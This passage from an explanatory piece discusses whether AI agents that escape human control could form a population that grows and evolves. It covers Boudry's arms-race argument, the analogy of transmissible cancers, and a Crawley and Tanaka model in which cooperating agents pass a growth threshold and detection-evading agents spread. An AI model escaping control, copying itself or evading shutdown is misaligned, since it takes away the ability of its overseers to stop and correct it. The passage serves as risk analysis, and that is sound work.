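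Boudry thinks selection might produce an AI with drives of its own after millions of rounds in the wild. Simpler forms of exploitation need far fewer rounds. Parasites typically appeared in Tierra after something like ten generations, judging by the ancestor's copying time. But Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start, and a parasite there is much simpler than a drive to dominate.

Rainey describes a biological case between these extremes. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as ordinary body cells, escaped the controls of the animal they arose in, and now spread from one animal to another as independent lineages. A tame population can therefore give rise to a feral one, though these cells could already divide. An escaped AI agent would need to copy itself and find computers to run on.

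If agents did escape, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. His argument relies on experience with less capable software, and he concedes that humans, with their large advantage in intelligence, exterminated several large animal species. But he argues that escaped agents would also have to compete with AI systems that remained under human control.

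### When a population of agents can grow

Selection among escaped agents would need a population that lasts. In October 2026 Crawley and Tanaka modelled when such a population would grow and when it would die out. In each interval, the agents try to add members by starting new agents or recruiting existing ones, while others run out of resources, lose access or get shut down:

change in N per interval = N × (κ × p − μ)

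Here N is the number of agents and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A success adds an average of κ agents for each one already in the population, and μ is the fraction lost. The population grows only if p is greater than μ / κ. With κ = 2 and μ = 0.4, more than 20% of attempts must succeed.

If agents work separately, p doesn't depend on how many there are, and neither does the direction of growth. If they cooperate on a single attempt, p rises with N:

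p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^(−β)

In this formula, p₀ is the success rate of a reference group of N₀ agents, and β sets how quickly the success rate rises with group size. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20%, and β is 0.035. A population of 16 shrinks, but one of more than about 463 grows, even though its individual agents are no better. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect.

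The numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that real agents are near a threshold. Doubling β would lower the threshold to about 86. The model assumes that resources never run short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Growth could stall if either assumption failed. OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents, though the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

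Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of agents fixed as the population changes, so their model describes growth but not selection. In a real population, agents better at avoiding detection would become more common if their copies inherited the ability, and average losses would fall. If μ fell by a tenth, from 0.4 to 0.36, the break-even success rate in the example would drop to 18% and the threshold from 463 agents to about 229. A population that started below the threshold might die out before selection lowered μ that much.
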